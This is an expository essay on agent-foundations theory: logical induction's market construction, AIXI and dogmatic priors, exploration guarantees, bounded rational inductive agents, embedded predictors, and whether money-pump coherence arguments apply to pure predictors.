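*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you know a computer's program but are unsure of its output. The output might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or the program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you haven't worked out but could by thinking alone. The second case is *logical uncertainty*. Most forecasters have both kinds, since they have neither all the data nor the time to work out everything the data imply.

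Faster computers would not remove the difficulty. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities for every sentence in a language that includes arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0, then "has probability 1" defines arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this, so no formula can define these probabilities, and no program can calculate them. The paper then considers a weaker framework based on what the axioms can prove. Formulas can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no program can calculate them.

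So any program that assigns credences to mathematical claims must fall short of full coherence, and the useful question is how its credences can still be reasonable. Garrabrant's team, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a program that revises its credences every day and becomes coherent only in the limit.

### A market in mathematical claims

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents for a sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)=0.75$, represents a credence of 0.75 in $\phi$.

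A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner has to assign good prices to sentences that this process has not reached.

A *trader* is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day in response to the prices so far. It must run in *polynomial time*, which means the number of steps it takes on day $n$ cannot grow faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The time limit therefore rises each day, but a trader will soon be unable to finish a calculation whose length doubles daily.

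Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* defines the value of these shares in each *world*, meaning each assignment of "true" or "false" to the sentences that follows the rules for words like "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The deductive process then publishes the theorem "$\phi$ or $\psi$". At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

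A trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to how much it could ever lose but no limit to how much it could gain. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $10 at risk. From day 20 on, every share it holds is worth $1, so it is 50 cents richer each day. Formally, if $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ is a world that the theorems published by day $n$ have not ruled out, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

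$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\Bigr\}\quad\text{over all days } n \text{ and all such worlds } \mathbb{W}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Without the limit on losses, a trader could take ever larger risks to cover its earlier ones, and its gains would prove nothing about the prices.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any computable sequence of prices that meets it a *logical inductor*. The criterion weakens the older requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against you. A bookmaker with a fast computer could make a sure profit from anyone who has 10% credence that a digit of π has a particular value. The criterion allows this because it rules out only gains that grow without limit and that a trader can find efficiently.

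### Buying at 40 cents and selling at 60

Every price must therefore converge to a limit. Suppose the price of a share in some sentence kept falling to 40 cents and rising to 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60, and wait for the next fall. It would gain 20 cents each time, or $20 after a hundred rounds, and would never be more than 40 cents down. This is exploitation, so a logical inductor's prices cannot keep swinging in this way. The trader can do this without any information about whether the sentence is true or what it means.

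In the full proof, the trader never holds more than one share, because its potential losses would have no limit if it kept buying more. Its orders must also change smoothly with the price, so it starts buying a fraction of a share when the price falls below 45 cents and reaches a full share at 40.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and build one from three parts called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

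Budgeter caps each trader's losses. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget places a first order that could lose $8 in some world that is still possible. Budgeter shrinks the order to five eighths of its size. Past winnings add to what the trader can risk, and a trader that has lost its whole budget places no more orders.

TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. It can list them because each polynomial-time trader is a program with a time limit, and a computer can run through all pairs of programs and time limits. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget $b$:

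$$\text{TradingFirm}_n=\sum_{k\le n}\;\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}$$

Here $B_n^{k,b}$ is the $k$th trader's order on day $n$ after Budgeter has limited it to $b$ dollars. The tenth trader with a $5 budget, for example, has a weight of $2^{-15}$, or 1/32,768. These shrinking weights limit the firm's total possible loss to $2. But if any one trader's gains are unlimited, any fixed fraction of them is also unlimited, so the firm exploits the market too.

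MarketMaker therefore only has to find prices that one very complicated trader, the firm, cannot exploit. Suppose the number of shares the firm orders is 0.70 minus the price in dollars, so that it buys below 70 cents and sells above. If MarketMaker tries 50 cents, the firm orders 0.2 of a share, so MarketMaker raises the price to 70 cents, where the order is zero.

With many sentences, the order for one share can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees that some set of prices is left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and so at most $1 over all days. Since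 the firm cannot exploit MarketMaker's prices, no trader in it can.

Traders' orders must change smoothly with price because Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that stable prices exist, applies only to continuous functions. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises makes no trade at some price in between, so that price is stable.

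### What inexploitable prices have in common

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, lists twelve features that writers since at least the 1950s have wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. The researchers designed logical inductors to have two of these features, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the inductor lacked the feature.

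A logical inductor's prices are *coherent in the limit*, meaning that the values they settle at obey all the laws of probability. Suppose the prices of a claim and its negation settled at values that added up to 90 cents. A trader could then buy one share of each every day and make about 10 cents on every pair, since each pair is worth exactly $1. Similar trades force the price of every provable sentence to $1 and the price of every refutable one to $0. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute settle strictly in between. Prices on a particular day can still violate the laws of probability. On day 17, for example, a logical inductor might put 12% on "A and B" and 1% on B.

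A program could eventually get theorems right by assigning probability 0 to every statement and changing it to 1 whenever a proof appeared. Logical inductors do much better because they can *learn ahead of proof*. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. You can prove it for any one input by running the program, but the run might take one day for the first input, ten days for the second and a hundred for the third. Once $n$ is large enough, a logical inductor is nevertheless almost certain by day $n$ that the output for the $n$th input is 0, 1 or 2. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly profit by buying a share in the latest case whenever its price was below 95 cents and waiting for the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas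 after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The inductor also learns relationships between claims that it cannot yet decide. Even if nothing indicates which of the three outputs the program will give, the prices of "0", "1" and "2" eventually add up to about $1.

When a sequence has no pattern that traders can use, the inductor relies on frequencies. To show this with π, Garrabrant and colleagues have to choose remote digits, because a polynomial-time trader can calculate the $n$th digit by day $n$. They use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that no trader can calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents until the deductive process determines the digit. If the price kept returning to 8 cents, traders could profit by buying at that price, since about one share in ten pays $1.

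The same reasoning produces *calibration*. If a logical inductor gives a probability of about 80% to infinitely many sentences in a sequence, then about 80% of those sentences are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is assigned a different remote digit of π. All the sentences in a group are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A credence of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a group of a billion turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far will have been true.

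A forecaster whose "80%" claims come true too rarely can easily fake calibration by also assigning 80% to a few statements it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, that no efficient rule can pick out sentences on which the prices are persistently too high or too low, as long as the proportion of true sentences among those picked converges.

This is close to Yudkowsky's epistemic efficiency, but with a precisely defined observer. With the exception just mentioned, a logical inductor is eventually efficient relative to every observer limited to polynomial time.

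Finally, a logical inductor has a kind of *self-trust*. In the long run, its current price for a claim matches the price it expects to assign later, so it never assigns a low probability while expecting to assign a high one tomorrow. On the assumption that a claim's price will later exceed 95 cents, it gives the claim a probability of at least about 95%, even if the current price is low.

Paradoxes are a sensible exception. Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner asks how confident you are in this claim: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become sure that it is true, you make it false, and if you become sure that it is false, you make it true. For a series of such claims, a logical inductor's prices get so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side they will fall on.

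### How much the guarantees are worth

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search and its patterns by trying every possible trader. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, which mixes all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor at all, but its basic scheme of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They left open the empirical question of whether a cut-down logical inductor with a small set of fast traders would work well in some limited domain.

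The guarantees are also asymptotic, so they hold from some day on, and that day may be extremely distant. You could replace all of a logical inductor's prices with zeros on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and it would still meet the criterion. So no finite record of forecasts, however bad, could show that a system is not a logical inductor.

No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could name, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence was provable. You could then find out whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence was provable, you would eventually find a proof. If it wasn't, its price would settle below $1, and you would eventually see it below a threshold after the day named for that threshold. But logicians have known since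 the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty but raises three objections. Logical induction makes no special use of the relationship between a general claim and its instances. It assumes a formal theory such as arithmetic and cannot explain why we should believe it. And it doesn't extend easily to claims outside formal logic.

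The first complaint is fair, but it is partly about a limitation of every computable method. Logical inductors don't always approach certainty about a general claim, even when every instance of it has been confirmed. For any length you name, a logical inductor given the standard axioms of arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof shorter than that length leads to a contradiction, assuming the axioms are consistent. Yet its credence that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction never approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can combine this kind of generalization with coherence in the limit. Mercier and colleagues trace the problem with the probabilities they study to a closely related condition.

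The two sides differ mainly in emphasis on the third complaint. Garrabrant's team note that the sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the inductor would then learn to predict the video. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that it can learn from such data, but object that it still doesn't account for how general claims about the world relate to particular ones.

Their alternative is to attach a game to each share. Consider the claim that at least one company will last for ever, which no observation can prove or refute. The holder of a share in this claim may exchange it for a share in the claim that one of a few named companies will last for ever. If someone holds a share in the claim that a particular company will last for ever, an opponent may name dates and make them exchange it for a share in the claim that the company still exists on those dates. After enough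 exchanges, only claims that someone can check remain. However, traders no longer always have an incentive to push the price to their own credence in the original claim, so it's less clear that prices are beliefs.

Some researchers question the reliance on track records. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical inductors, which give more weight to methods that have done well so far, with estimators that work from arguments about the particular quantity being estimated. Such an estimator would treat two quantities as independent until given an argument that they were connected. This approach might give better reasons for a single estimate, but researchers are still trying to formalize it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty.

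### Whether anything in the market wants to win

The traders in logical induction are programs that need not want anything. TradingFirm's list contains every polynomial-time trading program, including those that lose money every day and those that never trade. None of them changes its methods to become richer. A profitable trader can place larger orders and a ruined one drops out, so profits determine how much each trader's pattern influences the prices.

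MarketMaker is a better candidate for something with a goal, because it searches for prices at which the firm cannot win. But it searches over lists of numbers, and it tests each list by calculating what the firm's orders would be worth in various worlds. It doesn't ask what would happen if somebody read the prices. The deductive process publishes the same theorems on the same days whatever the prices are, so there is nothing for MarketMaker to gain by distorting them. (Sentences about the prices themselves are an exception, since their truth does depend on the prices.)

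Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by its consequences, which include calibration, coherence and learning to predict what is true before it is proved. These properties concern how well prices match the truth, so this defense, unlike Dutch book arguments, does not assume a preference for not losing money. On this reading, a trader's unlimited gains are a sign that the prices have missed a pattern that an efficient program could find.

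Logical induction is therefore a mathematical example of a strong predictor without goals. It is a specific algorithm with very strong guarantees about its predictions, but it has no utility function and takes no actions. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it "is not a decision-making algorithm" and that it doesn't choose what to reason about. If you cared only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, you would have no obvious way to make the algorithm concentrate on it.

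They suggest that a separate program could consult a logical inductor about which facts bear on the conjecture, then decide how to use its computing time, but that program would have a goal. The example does not settle whether a predictor that had to be fast could work without making such choices.

Using a logical inductor to choose actions would also take more than adding a goal. Suppose a deterministic program compares the results of doing *a* and doing *b*, and it will in fact do *a*. The statement that it does *b* is then logically false, like a statement that gives a wrong digit of π, and the inductor's probability for it goes to zero once the deductive process has refuted it. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that an inductor gives reasonable answers about what would follow from a false statement like this one. Later work on "bounded rational inductive agents" starts instead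 from choices and their rewards.

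## What perfect prediction lacks for good action

A logical inductor has no way to choose actions. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's older theory of prediction by adding actions and rewards, and called the resulting agent AIXI. Both Solomonoff's theory and AIXI assume unlimited computing power, so if AIXI acts badly, a lack of computing power can't be the reason.

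### From Solomonoff induction to AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor reads a sequence of symbols and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that assign probabilities to sequences. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a hypothesis $\nu$, written $K(\nu)$, is the length in bits of its shortest program on some reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. A hypothesis starts with the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so one that takes 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. The probability of the data $x_{1:t}$ is the weighted sum

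$$\xi(x_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:t})$$

The predictor learns by conditioning. Suppose "fair coin" takes 5 bits to describe and "always heads" takes 12, so "fair coin" starts out 128 times as probable. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024 under "fair coin" and 1 under "always heads", so afterwards "always heads" is 8 times as probable. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the predictor never discards a hypothesis consistent with the observations.

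If the true hypothesis $\mu$ is on the list, it is one term of the sum, so $\xi(x_{1:t})\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x_{1:t})$. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of someone who knew $\mu$ from the start by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is. If $\mu$ takes 500 bits, the excess never exceeds 500 bits, so the forecasts must eventually become almost as good as the truth allows. By an *invariance theorem*, using a different reference machine changes the length of every program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines. A 200-bit translator would therefore raise the limit from 500 bits to at most 700.

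AIXI takes an action $a_t$ at each step and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that assign probabilities to percepts when given a series of actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

This is still only a predictor, although it now answers questions about what would follow from each action. To get an agent, Hutter added a value for each policy $\pi$ (a rule that picks an action after any history $h$) and an instruction to maximize it:

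$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\bigl[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\mid h\bigr],\qquad \pi_{\text{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the result so that a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a value of 1.

AIXI is therefore an expected-utility maximizer, with $\xi$ as its credences and discounted reward as its utility. The reward signal isn't essential, since *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to any continuous utility function. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own starting weights. Other agents may still do better in a particular environment.

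### An agent that never tries the other lever

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can't be a comparable invariance theorem for AIXI. With some reference machines, AIXI behaves terribly and never recovers.

Imagine an agent with two levers. The left lever pays 0.2 every time and the right lever pays 1 every time, but the agent has to find this out. Now consider a hypothetical punishing world. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, this world gives exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture $\xi$. Once the agent pulls the right lever, it pays 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter build a new mixture from the two:

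$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu_{\text{punish}}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

They call this a *dogmatic prior*. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as legitimate a starting point as the original. It corresponds to a machine on which the punishing world has a very short program.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.05, so the punishing world has 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, of the total, and the ordinary mixture has about 0.09. Each pull of the left lever produces a reward that both had given the same probability, so conditioning leaves these shares unchanged. The most the agent can expect from pulling the right lever is

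$$0.91\times 0+0.09\times 1=0.09$$

This is below 0.1, so the agent will pull the left lever whenever it expects more than 0.1 from it. It expects about 0.2, so it pulls the left lever forever and never sees the evidence that would correct it. The same construction works for any computable policy and any positive $\varepsilon$, with shares of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

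This agent predicts almost as well as before. The ordinary mixture has a weight of 0.05 in $\xi'$, so the change can add at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, to the total penalty over all time. If somebody forced the agent to pull the right lever once, the unexpected reward would add about 3.5 of those bits and refute the punishing world. But nobody does, so the agent never makes the wrong forecast. The false belief lowers the agent's reward by 0.8 at every step without making its predictions less accurate.

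The agent also correctly predicts that it will get 0.2. Hutter had proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. But the agent is wrong about what would happen if it did something else, and a guarantee about observed data doesn't cover that.

Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. If the agent sees each bit afterwards, it learns to forecast the bits well but still announces wrong ones, because it expects punishment for deviating from the policy. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the prospect of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

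For an agent with a finite lifetime, *any* policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. So if we know only that a system maximizes expected utility, and nothing about its credences, we can't rule out any behaviour.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that a prior like this is an unnatural choice, but there is no accepted definition of a natural reference machine. One could require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. AIXI's difficulties also don't depend entirely on unnatural priors. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which gives the agent a reason to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough. The problem doesn't arise in some simpler classes of environment, including one in which the agent can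 always get back to any situation and gives enough weight to distant rewards.

### What exploration buys and what it costs

The remedy is to try actions that look worse than the best one. *Thompson sampling* is one way to do this. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In the lever example, about one draw in eleven would be a world without the special punishment, so the agent would eventually have a reason to try the right lever. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the value of this strategy converges to the best achievable value in any environment on the agent's list, even if the environment is random.

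An agent seems to need some randomness to approach the optimum in every computable environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) showed that, for reasonable ways of discounting, no agent is certain to approach the optimum in every deterministic computable environment. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) explains that this result applies to agents that never act at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) avoided this limit with an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. If this agent looks only a limited distance ahead, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones.

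Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, shows how little one has to add to a predictor. For each available action, it predicts the total reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and with a small probability it picks an action at random. It doesn't plan or simulate its surroundings. Kim and Lee prove that it can nevertheless get as close to optimal as one likes in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. (This condition is awkward, because those rewards depend on what the agent does, and so on its predictions.)

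Someone else can perform the experiments. Hutter showed in 2002 that if any policy could become optimal by learning from the results of someone else's actions, AIXI could too. Once AIXI has seen what happens when another person pulls the right lever, it no longer holds the dogmatic belief. AIQI lacks this property because it would learn how much reward the other person's behaviour brings, rather than how much its own would bring.

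But exploration can be disastrous. Suppose an agent has ten buttons, one of which destroys it, and it presses a random button on 1% of its steps. The chance that it presses the fatal button is then at least 1 in 1,000 per step, or about 63% over 1,000 steps. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. After that it counts as optimal, since no policy does better from inside a trap. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about the agent BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

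The dogmatic agent is therefore acting reasonably given its beliefs. If the right lever did lead to endless punishment, the agent would be correct to avoid it, and curious agents that pulled it would be punished forever. The agent cannot tell whether this is the case from logic and its past observations of the left lever.

### Promises and tests for limited reasoners

AIXI also can't exist, because no program can compute it. Leike showed that it is even further from being computable than Solomonoff's mixture. A program can approximate the mixture ever more closely by running hypotheses for longer. No such procedure works for AIXI itself, though one does work for agents that come within some margin of its value.

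Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from reasoners with limited computing power instead. Their *bounded rational inductive agent* faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options, and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it picks. It also has a set of hypotheses, typically all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes a choice and states an estimate of what it will get. It must meet two requirements:

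- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards on those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure 0.6 and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, but it can't do so in time. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. The option always pays that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. By the first requirement, its average reward must eventually be at least 0.6 too. Tickets pay only 0.5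 on average to anyone who can't predict the digits, so the agent has to take the sure option almost every time.

Suppose the sure option pays only 0.4 and a hypothesis recommends the ticket with a promised reward of 0.49. The ticket pays an average of about 0.01 more than promised per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same is true for a promised reward of 0.499, and so on, so the agent learns to value the ticket at 0.5.

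Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has failed often will get another chance. The design resembles the market in logical induction, except that the winning hypothesis decides what the agent does.

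An untested threat can't keep this agent at the left lever. The hypothesis "pull right and get 0.9" predicts more than 0.2, so the agent must test it, and it will find that the hypothesis is correct.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if each round includes an option that reliably pays at least a certain amount, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could have taken a sure sum instead. A similar guarantee holds for options whose rewards, like the digits of π, are predictable only on average.

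The theory also avoids asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, the question that stops a logical inductor from choosing actions. Suppose box A pays 0.5, and box B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it were going to choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B instead. If it were going to choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A. So no such agent can exist. A bounded rational inductive agent needs to know only what it gets from the boxes it opens. Box B pays nothing whenever the agent opens it, so the agent learns to choose A.

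These guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't cover any particular decision. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. By design, it learns to pick whatever gives the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later ones. If the right lever gave a reward of 0.9 once and then ruined every later round, the guarantees would not stop the agent from pulling it.

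The requirements also don't make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI's list of hypotheses contains only environments that a program can at least approximate in a certain way, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in that way. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the list, so the guarantee of accurate prediction doesn't apply there.

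Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats its actions as evidence about which universe it is in. They construct a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictor's forecasts converge to the truth, even when the other agents are also learning.

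Even this doesn't settle what the agent will do. Meulemans and colleagues discuss two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows at first that the other is a copy. Against a copy, cooperating means that the other cooperates too, so it brings 2 instead of 1. Against an unrelated player, it costs a point whatever the other does. So each agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. (Causal decision theorists would object that one's choice can't affect the other player's, and would defect even against a known copy.)

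The agents start by defecting, and each round of matching moves makes them more confident that they face a copy. But suppose they also think 30% of unrelated players would defect every time. If they start out 30% confident that they face a copy, they eventually pass 50% and cooperate from then on. If they start at 20%, their confidence never rises above about 45%, and they defect forever. Both agents then predict every move correctly, and neither discovers that cooperating would have doubled its reward.

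## Whether money-pump arguments apply to a pure predictor

AIXI pursues reward coherently because Hutter designed it to. Yudkowsky and others argue that capable AI systems will tend to become coherent even if nobody designs them that way. They reason that a system with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it prefers to have, and that whatever makes the system capable should also tend to stop these losses. If this argument applied to every capable system, it would apply to near-ideal predictors too.

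### Four axioms and a slice of pizza

The standard account of coherent preferences comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Unlike Savage's theorem, it takes the probabilities as given. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

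- *Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity* requires that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence* requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, even if the coin is biased.
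- *Continuity* applies when the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It must then give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if X is likely enough, and keep Y if X is unlikely enough.

*Math for AI safety* presents this theorem as one answer to why we should expect agents to maximize expected utility. But the theorem only connects the axioms to utilities. It doesn't give an agent a reason to obey the axioms, which is what money-pump arguments are meant to do.

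Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she has a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay one cent to swap it for a topping she prefers. She pays a cent for pineapple, another for onion, and a third for mushroom. She is back where she started but three cents poorer, and a hundred rounds would cost her $3. In Yudkowsky's version, she pays only for the first swap. No utilities fit her preferences, because the utility of onion would have to be higher than itself.

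A similar trick works against people who violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one with a coin toss in front of it. Suppose such a person gets nothing if the coin lands heads, and gets whichever option a switch selects if it lands tails. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another cent to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she loses one cent if the coin lands heads and two cents if it lands tails.

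*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) covers these arguments at book length. Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. Someone who violates it might pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss.

### Yudkowsky's argument step by step

The Arbital entry on why optimized agents should look coherent combines examples like these with a claim about how powerful AI will come about. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

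1. In some circumstances, an agent with incoherent preferences or credences will do things that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimization removes behaviour that is clearly worse than a cheap alternative.
3. Powerful AI systems will have gone through strong and general optimization.
4. If humans can predict a costly incoherence in advance, a powerful system can also find it and remove it cheaply.
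5. So humans won't be able to predict specific, costly incoherences in such a system, and should reason about it as if it were coherent.

Nothing in this process has to aim at coherence. The agent might notice that it is wasting money, its programmers might object to the waste, or reinforcement learning might favour behaviour that wastes less. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computing power, so he concludes only that the system will *appear* coherent to us.

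He also describes several exceptions. An incoherence might survive if it never makes the agent lose anything. An optimization process might overlook a particular incoherence, although the agent's own attempts to improve itself would have to overlook it too. Finally, a system might be powerful without being sufficiently optimized, for example by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware. He does not treat this last exception as negligible, since he has given a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization.

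A pretrained predictor fits the exception only in part. Training optimizes it very strongly, but only to reduce prediction error, so the optimization isn't general in the way the argument requires. Training would remove a tendency to pay to swap pizzas in a circle if that tendency made forecasts worse, but otherwise might leave it alone.

### What a predictor has to lose

The money-pump argument assumes preferences among outcomes, resources that the system can lose, and a process that removes losing behaviour. Yudkowsky acknowledges much of this. He notes that the pizza example assumes a preference for having more money, and suggests that anyone who objects should think of the cent as wasted time.

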